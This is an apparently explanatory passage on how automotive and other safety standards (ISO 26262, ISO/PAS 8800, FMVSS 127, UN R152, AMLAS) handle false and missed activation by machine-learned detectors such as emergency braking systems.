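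These grades apply to malfunctions. Grade C determines how carefully engineers must develop the braking software, and it requires fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 10 million hours. It doesn't limit how often a working detector may mistake a shadow for a pedestrian.

### From an acceptance criterion to a test under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 deals with that second kind of error. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They improve the design to handle the known hazardous scenarios, and test to find the unknown ones, such as a bus shelter triggering false braking.

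The developer also has to decide how much harm is acceptable and turn that decision into something testable. An annex to the standard describes a calculation much like the one Oboril and colleagues used:

rate of harm = rate of the error × share of errors that expose someone × share of those that nobody prevents from becoming a crash × share of crashes that cause the harm

Suppose a carmaker accepts one injury from false braking in 100 million hours of driving. Someone is close behind in 10 per cent of false activations, 5 per cent of those lead to a collision, and 20 per cent of collisions injure someone. One false activation in 1,000 therefore injures someone, so the car may brake falsely once in 100,000 hours. Showing this takes about 300,000 hours without a false activation, compared with 300 million hours if the carmaker counted injuries directly.

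For missed activations, suppose the carmaker accepts the same injury rate and a demand occurs once in 10,000 hours. If the driver prevents half of the crashes and half of the rest cause an injury, the system may miss at most 1 demand in 2,500. Without a driver to prevent crashes, it may miss at most 1 in 5,000.

The developer has to justify each of these shares and the accepted injury rate. If most false braking happens in dense traffic, someone will be close behind in far more than 10 per cent of cases, and the target will be too lax.

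### SMIRK under ISO/PAS 8800

The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes a framework that adapts ISO 26262 to the malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to its functional insufficiencies. SMIRK is older than this document, and its developers followed another method, but it can illustrate the steps:

1. Engineers begin with the hazards and requirements of the whole vehicle, which they have to work out under the other standards. For SMIRK, these are missed pedestrians, ghost braking and the "if and only if" rule.
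2. They derive AI safety requirements from these. This means defining the possible inputs more precisely, deciding which wrong outputs matter, and choosing measures and thresholds. SMIRK's limits of 7 per cent for misses and 0.1 per cent for false positives are thresholds of this kind.
3. They specify the data. ISO/PAS 8800 has separate clauses on analysing the safety of a dataset, writing its requirements, and designing, building, checking and maintaining it. If SMIRK's developers had asked what could go wrong when every training figure wears casual or business clothes, they might have foreseen the problem with the construction worker.
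4. They choose safeguards, such as SMIRK's network for rejecting unfamiliar images.
5. They test the model alone, then the AI system, and finally its performance in the vehicle. SMIRK's developers did all of this in a simulator.
6. They analyse the failures. Skoglund and colleagues describe three parts to this: estimating the risk, finding the root cause and choosing a remedy. For the construction worker, the likely cause is missing data, so the remedy could be new training images.
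7. They combine the evidence into an argument that the AI system is safe enough.
8. They collect data from vehicles in use and regularly re-examine the argument. If they retrain the model, they must validate and approve it again.

When an AI system can't meet its requirement, engineers may also have to go back to earlier steps and change the vehicle around it, for example by adding a different type of sensor or restricting the conditions in which the function operates. Skoglund and colleagues mention unsuitable data, poor performance in new conditions and insufficient evidence as possible reasons a system might not meet its requirement.

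ISO/PAS 8800 also classifies errors by their effect on safety. This matters when engineers count false positives, because some have no such effect, such as the SMIRK box that counted as a false positive only because of a stray pixel.

The link between the first two steps is the weakest. Nolte and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for requiring engineers to trace vehicle-level requirements to the model without explaining how. An engineer may know that the car must brake for pedestrians, but the document gives no formula for converting this into a figure such as 7 per cent of images. Methods such as those of Pai and of Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues are meant to help with this conversion.

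In the introduction to the final draft, ISO writes that it is impossible to specify in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. This is a fair reason for not setting one error rate for every function, but a weaker one for setting none for a common function such as emergency braking.

### A battery is easier than a camera

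Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment. If the safety function is to stop charging, overcharging is a missed activation and stopping early is a false one.

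Estimating a battery's charge avoids several of the problems with cameras. The network has only three inputs (voltage, current and temperature), and the charge level is clearly defined and can be measured with laboratory equipment. Skoglund and colleagues consider ISO 21448 unnecessary here because the system has no complex sensors.

It also allows a simpler monitor. In Skoglund and colleagues' design, conventional software checks voltage and temperature, and blocks the network's estimate before the battery overheats dangerously. The monitor can detect this danger without estimating the battery's charge, whereas a monitor for missed pedestrians needs some way to detect them. They warn, however, that if the monitor can't handle every type of failure, the network must still meet some of the safety requirements.

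They tested how the network responds to faulty inputs. A computer stores each input as 64 bits. In each experiment, they fixed one bit of one input permanently at 0 or 1 and compared the resulting estimates with the originals. They tested both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, which makes 372 combinations.

The effect depended strongly on which bit was stuck. All inputs lay between 0 and 1, where a few bits determine a number's approximate size. If the 12th bit sticks at 1, an input of 0.9 becomes 1.8. If the 11th bit sticks at 1, 0.4 becomes 1.6. Both results are outside the range the network normally receives. Sticking any of the third to tenth bits at 1 had no effect, because they were already 1.

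Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by faults in the current and then the temperature. But when bits stuck at 0, the temperature input changed most. The size of an input error was a poor guide to the size of the error in the estimate because the network weighted the three inputs differently. The effect of a fault also depended on the charge level. For example, sticking the 11th voltage bit at 1 had a significant effect only when the charge was below 44 per cent.

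These results are a good reason to check the inputs, but they don't show that the complete system is safe. Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor for later. The network's data came from discharging batteries, but overcharging happens during charging. The published error measures also don't distinguish an estimate 10 points too low from one 10 points too high. Only an estimate that is too low leads to overcharging, so a safety assessment would need to count the two errors separately.

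### When nobody is driving

ISO 26262 defines controllability by the driver's ability to avoid harm, which doesn't apply to a car without a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two additional measures. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over control to a backup that brings it to a safe condition in time. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

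The first matters mainly for missed activations, because the backup takes over the driver's role of catching them. The second matters for false activations, because a driver who can't anticipate sudden braking has less time to react.

Shinde and colleagues grade transferability from T0, the best, to T3, and compare the grade designers claim with the grade tests support. Suppose a lorry can normally pull onto the hard shoulder and its designers claim T0. If tests with a blocked shoulder support only T2, the claim is invalid for that situation, and the company must change the design or keep the lorry off roads with blocked shoulders. The proposal has no official standing, and it still needs thresholds for each type of vehicle and set of conditions.

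ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of automated driving systems as a whole. According to ISO, one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. UL 4600 is broader and less prescriptive. According to the National Academies, it requires a developer to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, covering design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. A developer following either document must address both unnecessary and missing braking, but has to set and justify its own limits for each.

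### The general standard and its AI supplement

ISO 26262 is the automotive version of IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics in general. IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on failures, but its software requirements were written for conventional programs. It advises against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest.

In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on using AI in such systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical adoption of it. A technical report offers guidance and can't impose requirements. TR 5469 suggests working out what a developer needs to do from two classifications, the first of which concerns how the system uses AI. The examples in this table show how one pedestrian detector could fall into different levels:

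| Use of the detector | Usage level |
|---|---|
| It starts emergency braking by itself | A1 |
| It checks the braking system for faults but makes no decisions | A2 |
| It labels images for developing a braking function that acts by itself | B1 |
| It labels images for developing a function that makes no decisions | B2 |
| It slows the car early, so that emergency braking is needed less often | C |
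| It draws pedestrians on a display that can't affect the brakes | D |

The second classification concerns the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, because the AI can't affect the safety function. At the other levels, they are enough only for Class I, while Class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements" and Class III has no accepted solution. A model may keep learning while in use only at level D.

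Parts of one component can fall into different classes. The software library that multiplies the numbers in a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The report gives no numerical test for choosing between those two, so the classification depends on a judgement about the evidence and can't replace that evidence. A developer who believes that testing and monitoring make SMIRK's detector safe enough would put it in Class II, while a sceptic could put it in Class III.

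ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used alongside existing safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance, according to the proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

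### Aviation

Aircraft engineers traditionally trace each software requirement to the code that implements it, but they can't do this for a neural network's parameters. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on proposed guidance for AI trustworthiness. The proposal, which isn't binding, includes what EASA calls learning assurance, meaning evidence about the data, the training and how well the model performs on new inputs.

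EASA intended the guidance to work with ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that was still a draft at the time. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE, in the US, are responsible for it. The standard treats a trained model and the processing around it as one unit, called a machine learning constituent.

Aviation engineers also have an established way of handling the two errors, which is to assess the loss of a function and its malfunction as separate failure conditions, each with its own severity. In Pai's taxiing system, both conditions were minor. Their severities could differ in a system that warns of an obstacle during take-off, because a false warning at high speed might cause a pilot to brake too late to stop on the runway.

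### European rules for machinery and AI

European law is stricter about some learned components in machinery, such as a camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which as adopted applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

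The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory, but it may not cover a frozen network, whose behaviour evolved during training and doesn't evolve after release. If frozen networks are excluded, most of the networks engineers currently use for safety would be exempt from the compulsory outside assessment, even though a frozen network can fail to detect a hand just as easily.

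The EU's AI Act adds obligations for high-risk AI systems, including some that serve as safety components, but these obligations do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them and, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products covered by other EU safety laws.

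The second date applies differently to different products. The AI Act lists cars and aircraft separately, and most of its high-risk obligations don't apply to them directly. Instead, the EU has to take those obligations into account when it writes new vehicle and aviation rules. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendments, treats machinery as a special case.

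Where the high-risk obligations apply, the provider must ensure an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use. The obligations don't set a maximum rate for false or missed activation.

### Can engineers treat a model as specialised software?

Salay and Czarnecki made one of the most thorough attempts to adapt ISO 26262 to machine learning. They reviewed every software requirement in the standard and kept those that still made sense. Where they found gaps, they proposed new requirements on partial specifications, training data, the choice of model and the training procedure. They also added a point early in development for deciding whether to use machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 contains a similar gap analysis, so this approach has had some success.

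The National Academies propose a more fundamental change to the usual process, which moves from requirements to code and then through matching stages of testing. They would divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios and collect enough data to reach a chosen accuracy in each one, so that good results in common scenarios can't hide poor ones in rare scenarios. A separate team would gather the test data. Several teams could also write the requirements independently, since agreement between them would suggest that the requirements are sound. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

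Nolte and colleagues think standards and researchers separate AI from other software too sharply. They attribute much of the difficulty to the open world, and would rather use the same analysis of safe behaviour for both kinds of system, adding special methods only for problems that come from the model itself.

TR 5469 lets engineers treat the code that runs a model as ordinary software. They can treat the model's parameters the same way if they set the parameters by hand or can analyse and verify them after training. Such analysis and verification is often possible for a simple linear formula, but neural networks are often too complex for it, so they need a different approach.

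These positions are closer than they seem, because nobody proposes reviewing 7.5 million parameters like lines of code. The main question is whether a rigorous process can replace a measured error rate. ISO 26262 assumes that it can for conventional software. But a team could follow every step of a good process for training a pedestrian detector and still not know whether it misses 1 per cent of pedestrians or 10 per cent. Treating a model as specialised software therefore works for its code, version control and installation in the vehicle, but somebody still has to measure how often the model is wrong and decide whether that is acceptable.

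### Who decides what is acceptable?

TR 5469 refers developers to general principles for accepting risk, and these can lead to different answers:

- Under GAMAB, a French principle, a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one. Emergency braking would probably pass easily, because it appears to prevent far more crashes than it causes.
- Under ALARP, a developer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A carmaker that could halve false braking with a cheap software update would have to do so, even if the system already prevented more crashes than it caused.
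- Under MEM, a new system must not add noticeably to a person's natural risk of death. The European railway standard that uses this principle derives a limit of about one death per 100,000 people a year. This protects individuals, including drivers who gain nothing from the braking system in the car ahead.

The choice of principle affects how a developer weighs the two errors. Under GAMAB, fewer missed activations can make up for more false ones if total harm decreases. A limit on individual risk may not allow that exchange if the extra harm falls on particular people, such as motorcyclists who often ride close behind other vehicles.

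As a result, two carmakers can follow the same standards and set very different limits. One might accept a false activation every 10,000 hours and the other only one in a million hours, and each could defend its choice with a documented argument. Because the standards don't fix a number, carmakers can adapt it to a quiet rural road or a crowded motorway, but a buyer can infer little from compliance about how often the car will brake without cause. Governments set some fixed limits in official performance tests.

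## Do official tests cover both false and missed activation?

The US standard for emergency braking covers both missed and false activation, but unequally. A car must avoid hitting a dummy vehicle or pedestrian across wide ranges of speed. It must also not brake hard in two harmless situations, each tested at a single speed. Testers judge only what the car does, so the tests are the same whether a trained network or hand-written code recognises the danger.

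NHTSA issued this standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, in May 2024 for cars and light trucks weighing up to 4,536 kg when loaded. The text in force is in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

FMVSS 127 states the "if" half of the rule as a general duty. A car must brake automatically when a collision is imminent with a vehicle ahead, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, or with a pedestrian, at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. The "only if" half is not a general duty, because the limit on false braking applies only in the two track tests. A car that braked hard under every bridge could therefore comply with FMVSS 127, although NHTSA could still investigate it for a safety defect.

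The standard defines emergency braking as a response to "vehicles, objects, and road users". Porsche worried that the word "objects" would cause confusion, since one of the two false activation tests uses a steel plate that the car must not brake for. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the document that accompanied the rule, NHTSA replied that the definition doesn't oblige a car to react to every object, which would be unreasonable because drivers meet so many harmless ones. For the same reason, two tests can't show much about false activation in general.

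### The no-contact tests

In each of these tests, the car must warn the driver and then brake so that it doesn't touch the target. The testers can pick any value within the ranges the rule gives.

| Target | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
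| Vehicle that starts braking 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

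In tests that include driver braking, a machine presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (about 4 metres per second squared), and the system has to supply the rest of the braking.

Because the testers can choose any speed in a range, a manufacturer can't prepare for only a few known speeds. But the test conditions are very simple. The track is dry, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain, fog or smoke. The testers don't drive towards or away from a low sun. The car never passes under a bridge or an overhead sign, and apart from the targets there is nothing within 7.4 metres of its path on either side. The general duty to brake also applies only under these conditions, so they are rather like an operational design domain written by the regulator.

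The tests specify a mannequin, including how it looks and reflects radar, instead of defining a pedestrian. This makes the result objective, but it narrows what a pass means for a learned component. A network could recognise the adult mannequin at every speed and still miss people in wheelchairs. A manufacturer could even train its network on pictures of the mannequin.

Campaign groups asked NHTSA to add tests with cyclists and with people using wheelchairs or other mobility devices. NHTSA limited the performance requirements to pedestrians, pending more research. The child mannequin appears only in the test with parked cars, which is run in daylight, while about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

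### The two false activation tests

In the first of these tests, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate, 2.4 metres wide and 3.7 metres long, like those used to cover trenches in roads. In the second, it drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. Both tests take place in daylight. The testers run each one with and without pressing the brake, to check whether the system adds too much to the driver's own braking.

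The car fails if the system adds 0.25 g or more to any deceleration from the driver's braking, but a false warning without braking isn't a failure. The limit applies to peak deceleration, regardless of how long the braking lasts. A car that braked at just under 0.25 g would lose almost 9 km/h in one second and about 26 km/h (16 mph) in three. In the Tesla investigation, drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, so some of those events could have stayed within the limit.

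These tests rule out a system that always brakes. They also catch two plausible mistakes: braking for a large piece of metal lying flat on the road because it reflects radar strongly, and mistaking a parked car for an obstacle because the system predicts its own path badly. A camera network that brakes for shadows would probably pass both tests, since neither includes a shadow likely to trigger braking.

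The tests also cannot measure how often a car brakes without cause. Each approach takes five seconds, so one run of each test, with and without the driver braking, covers about 20 seconds of driving. A car that braked falsely once an hour, a rate nobody would tolerate, would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of doing so in a random 20 seconds.

NHTSA discussed two other ways of dealing with false activation: having manufacturers document that they followed a process standard, or having their cars store data. The final standard includes neither. Stored data would have been more useful for estimating the rate of false activation, since they could have come from ordinary roads.

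FMVSS 127 also limits what a driver can do about false braking. A manufacturer may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, except in police vehicles, and the system must return to its normal setting each time the car starts. Another function, such as a towing mode, may turn the system off as a side effect. Unlike pilots, who could turn off Auto GCAS if it annoyed them and lose its protection, drivers will keep the protection but have to tolerate false activations.

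### Why stopping in time means deciding early

NHTSA received more than 1,000 comments on its 2023 proposal. Carmakers supported emergency braking in general but objected most strongly to the no-contact requirement. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called it impracticable and predicted more false activations, less authority for the driver and unstable cars. Some commenters asked NHTSA to allow some failed runs. NHTSA answered that a well-designed system should avoid both false and missed activation, and it kept the requirement.

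A little arithmetic helps in judging who was right. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared from speed v needs v²/14 metres to stop. At constant speed, it would cover that distance in v/14 seconds, so that is how long before impact it must start braking:

- At 40 km/h, it must start 0.8 seconds before impact.
- At 80 km/h, it must start 1.6 seconds before impact.

Steering 2 metres sideways to avoid an obstacle takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, assuming a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. Below about 45 km/h, the system can therefore wait to brake until the driver can no longer swerve. At 80 km/h, it has to brake fully about 0.7 seconds before that point, so it brakes unnecessarily if the driver was about to change lanes.

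Pedestrians make the problem harder. In one test, a car travels at 60 km/h while an adult walks from the right at 5 km/h, on course to be hit a quarter of the way across the car's front. The car must start braking 1.2 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian is still about 1.2 metres outside its path if the car is 1.8 metres wide. A real pedestrian at that distance might be about to stop at the kerb, and a camera cannot detect whether she will.

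None of the tests includes a pedestrian who walks towards the road and then stops. A system that braked for everyone walking towards the road would do well in the no-contact tests and no worse in the false activation tests, where the only objects beside the car's path are parked cars. The manufacturers' concern is reasonable, because the no-contact tests reward braking early, while the danger is still uncertain, and no test penalises it.

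The calculation doesn't show that false activations must increase. A better detector, or better prediction of where people will walk, can reduce both errors, and carmakers have other reasons to avoid false braking, such as complaints and recalls. But the calculation does explain why several opponents preferred a mixed rule that would allow no contact at low and middle speeds and require only a sufficient reduction in speed at high ones.

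Suppliers disagreed about the no-contact requirement. Adasky and Luminar said current technology could meet it, while ZF, Aptiv and Hyundai Mobis said it wasn't practicable. Adasky makes thermal cameras and Luminar made laser sensors, so both had a commercial interest in a strict rule, just as carmakers had one in a lenient rule.

NHTSA's proposal set no upper speed limit for the general duty to brake. Manufacturers said this was impracticable or would cause false activations, and in response NHTSA set final limits of 145 km/h and 73 km/h. It also gave manufacturers five years to comply instead of three or four.

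### What five runs can show

NHTSA tested six cars in 2023 to check that the requirements were achievable, usually with five runs in each condition. The Toyota Corolla Hybrid came closest to meeting them on the lead-vehicle tests. It avoided a stationary vehicle at every speed up to 80 km/h and a slower one at every speed tested. But when both vehicles were travelling at 80 km/h and the one in front braked, the Corolla collided with it in three of five runs.

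That last test allows very little time. If the vehicle in front is 12 metres ahead and brakes at 0.5 g, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared has to be braking fully within about 1.2 seconds. The Corolla passed every lead-vehicle condition at least once, but not reliably. One success is some evidence that the standard is practicable, which NHTSA has to show, but a driver would care more about the other three runs.

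The five runs are too few to estimate the car's success rate in that condition precisely. Two successes in five give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 85 per cent.

In five runs toward a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, the BMW iX avoided contact four times and hit the target once, at 49.4 km/h. It had hardly slowed, which looks more like a missed activation than late braking. At 10 km/h it again avoided contact in four runs and hit the target in one, at 9.6 km/h. The first three runs at 50 km/h were all free of contact, so testers who stopped there would have recorded no impact at that speed.

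In the pedestrian tests, one car avoided the mannequin at all tested speeds. Another car, driving at up to 50 km/h, avoided an adult mannequin walking along the road by day, but didn't avoid it at any tested speed in the dark. Some cars hit the mannequin at 10 km/h and avoided it at much higher speeds, so passing at one speed doesn't guarantee passing at a lower one.

This research covered only lead vehicles and pedestrians. We can't tell from it whether the cars with the most clean runs also braked most often without cause.

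FMVSS 127 sets no number of runs and allows no failures. In principle, a single contact shows that a car doesn't comply, but a clean run is much weaker evidence that it does. By the calculation for tests without errors, a car that passes five runs out of five could still have a miss rate of up to 45 per cent.

The lack of an allowance for failed runs affects design more than measurement. If testers carry out 100 runs over the various conditions, a car that fails 1 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of passing them all. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need to fail no more than about once in 2,000 runs. A cautious manufacturer would therefore aim for a much lower miss rate than the tests can demonstrate. If it can't improve its detector enough, it may lower the confidence threshold, which would cause more false activations on the road.

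### How the UN rule handles failed runs

Many commenters who disliked the no-contact requirement wanted NHTSA to align its standard with UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in Europe and several other markets. That regulation requires a car to avoid contact at lower speeds but allows it to hit the target at higher speeds if it has slowed enough.

It also accepts some failures. Testers run each scenario twice and, if one of the two runs fails, may repeat it once. The car passes the scenario with two good runs, subject to a limit on the total share of failed runs. If s is the chance of a good run, the chance of passing a scenario is

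s² + 2s²(1 − s)

The first term is for two good runs at once, and the second is for one good run, one failure and a successful repeat.

| Share of runs in which the car avoids contact | Chance of passing one run | Chance of passing five out of five | Chance of passing under the UN scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1% | 35% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 97% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 99.97% |

A car as unreliable as the Corolla appeared to be in its hardest test would pass a UN-style scenario about a third of the time. The repeat makes the test fairer to manufacturers, because a good car rarely fails over one unlucky run. It also reduces the pressure to accept more false braking for the last fraction of a per cent of reliability. But no version of the test can distinguish a car that misses one target in 100 from one that misses one in 1,000.

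The UN regulation takes almost the opposite approach to false activation from the American one. It gives manufacturers a general duty to design the system to avoid emergency braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision. They demonstrate this mainly in an assessment of the system's design and safety documents, before an authority approves the car.

In principle, this duty covers bridges, shadows and hesitant pedestrians, but it sets no permitted rate, so the outcome depends on how thorough the assessor is. The US would find such a duty hard to copy because its law requires vehicle safety standards to be stated in objective terms, which favours a steel-plate test with a 0.25 g limit over an assessor's judgement.

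### Will the 2029 deadline hold?

As of December 2026, most new cars must meet FMVSS 127 from 1 September 2029, and those from small manufacturers a year later. Both dates may change.

The Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and the sports car maker Scuderia Cameron Glickenhaus petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule, according to NHTSA (2025). In November 2024 the agency granted parts of the petitions but left the standard largely unchanged. The Alliance's president called this a disastrous decision that would frustrate drivers without really improving safety, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The Alliance challenged the rule in court on 17 January 2025. The new administration froze pending regulations three days later, and in February the court put the case on hold at the government's request.

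On 23 March 2026 the government told the court that it was preparing an amendment to give manufacturers two more years. The proposal, which NHTSA published on 24 November, would move the main deadline to 1 September 2031 and the small-manufacturer deadline to 2032. It would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add procedures for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions. The public has 60 days from formal publication to comment, so the 2029 deadline remains the law for now.

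NHTSA's stated reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests for the New Car Assessment Program, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in poor light. The program rates cars for buyers and doesn't bind manufacturers. In 2024, NHTSA had expected most cars to meet the standard through better software, with only about 5 per cent needing an extra radar. The new results suggest that NHTSA was too optimistic, or at least that manufacturers had not yet made the effort.

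*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it further endangers road users. The group found the delay especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. Nearly all new cars already have emergency braking, so the delay would postpone improvements in its performance, particularly at night. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year.

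NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking. The request is sensible but late, because the 2024 dispute was largely about whether strict no-contact tests would increase false activations, and data from cars in use would have been the best way to settle it.

### Defibrillators have a limit for each error

The test for automated external defibrillators is more balanced. A bystander attaches the device to someone who has collapsed, and its software analyses the heart rhythm and decides whether to advise a shock. A missed activation is a failure to recognise ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that a shock can stop, while a false activation is advising a shock for a rhythm that doesn't need one.

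The international standard for these devices, IEC 60601-2-4, requires both a sensitivity above 90 per cent for ventricular fibrillation and a specificity above 95 per cent for rhythms that don't call for a shock. Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is 100 per cent minus the false alarm rate.

The American Heart Association's 1997 recommendations go further by separating the types of rhythm. They specify at least 200 recordings of pronounced ventricular fibrillation and at least 100 of normal rhythm. Measured sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation must exceed 90 per cent, and specificity for normal rhythm must exceed 99 per cent. To allow for chance, testers must also be 90 per cent confident that the true sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation is above 87 per cent.

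Cardiologists can set a limit for each type of harmless rhythm because the list of known types is fairly short. They can collect recordings of each type, agree on the labels and test any device on the same recordings, including one with a learned classifier. Nobody has a comparable list of everything harmless that a car may pass.

The limits wouldn't transfer to a car either. A defibrillator makes a few decisions about a person who is already unconscious, so dangerous rhythms are common among its inputs and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent is tolerable. The braking system in the earlier example makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a specificity of 95 per cent would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour. A regulator who wanted a similar pair of limits for cars would have to limit false activations per hour of ordinary traffic instead.

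## How are the pieces of evidence combined into a safety case?

Official tests only partly cover false and missed activation, so developers combine the test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case has four main parts. Claims are what the developer wants to show, such as "SMIRK rarely misses a pedestrian". Evidence includes test results and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claims, and it usually involves splitting each claim into smaller ones until a single piece of evidence can support each. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proof, such as "the car stays on rural roads in daylight". If an assumption is false, the claim may be false even if every test result is correct.

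The case for a braking system needs separate claims about false and missed activation, because evidence about one says little about the other.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method, covers the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. It also mentions a wildfire alert system whose safety argument centres on two errors, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. AMLAS was written for models that learn from labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error.

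SMIRK's developers followed an earlier version of AMLAS, which calls for 34 items. Six are blank argument templates and six are the completed arguments. The other 22 are requirements, descriptions, data, logs, test results and the model itself.

**Scoping** establishes what the component must do in its system and surroundings. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a stop sign in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of it. The chance of detecting a sign that isn't there must be below 1 per cent per image. At ten images a second, that would still allow almost 360 false detections an hour, so other software would have to filter out nearly all of them. This stage assumes safety engineers have already found the right requirements for the whole vehicle.

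**Requirements** express these needs as quantities developers can measure. Paterson and colleagues advise using several measures, but their example uses only one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are real, across all confidence thresholds. A model could keep the same score while missing fewer objects but making more false detections, or the reverse. SMIRK's developers set separate limits for missed and false detections.

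**Data** must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Developers need examples of the danger in all relevant conditions to limit missed activations, and examples of harmless things that resemble it to limit false activations. Paterson and colleagues name trees and advertising boards as things a detector might mistake for stop signs, but they don't specifically require examples of either in any of their five example data requirements.

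SMIRK's data requirements call for every type of pedestrian in its domain. The developers met this requirement by spreading the eight pedestrian figures across three data sets, which left no child or construction worker in the training data. Cylinders were the only harmless objects in the development images, and they appeared in only about 0.23 per cent of them.

**Learning** covers training the model and recording why the developers chose it. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing candidates' rates of false and missed activation and choosing one that no other candidate beats on both. SMIRK's developers instead ranked models by average precision because an assessor can interpret it easily. One of their main lessons was that the whole team needs to agree on such a score, since it builds in trade-offs. The car uses only one confidence threshold, and the model with the best average precision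 may not have the fewest errors of either kind at that threshold.

**Verification** tests the model on data not used in its development. AMLAS recommends including an unusually large share of difficult cases, such as signs in fog. For false activations, the difficult cases would be harmless objects that look dangerous.

Deployment puts the model into the complete system. The car's computer may need a compressed version of the model, for example, so developers have to repeat the verification tests there. They also have to plan for errors. In SMIRK's safety case, the acceptable response to an unfamiliar image is to leave the car to the driver. This prevents a false activation, but if the image shows a pedestrian, only the driver can prevent a collision.

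### SMIRK's 38 scenarios

To design the 25 drives towards pedestrians and the 13 towards shapes described earlier, SMIRK's developers listed possible values for features such as a pedestrian's appearance, position and speed. This gave 2,430 combinations for pedestrians and 324 for shapes. They used a program to choose small sets of these combinations, meant to include every pair of values at least once. They also repeated each chosen scenario with its numbers changed randomly by up to 10 per cent, and recorded all the repeats as successful.

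But the published list has some gaps. All 13 shapes move across the road from one side, although the developers had also listed standing still and starting on the road as possibilities. The tests for false activation therefore don't include a cone standing in the lane. The car also never approached the construction worker at more than about 46 km/h, while SMIRK's domain allows 70 km/h.

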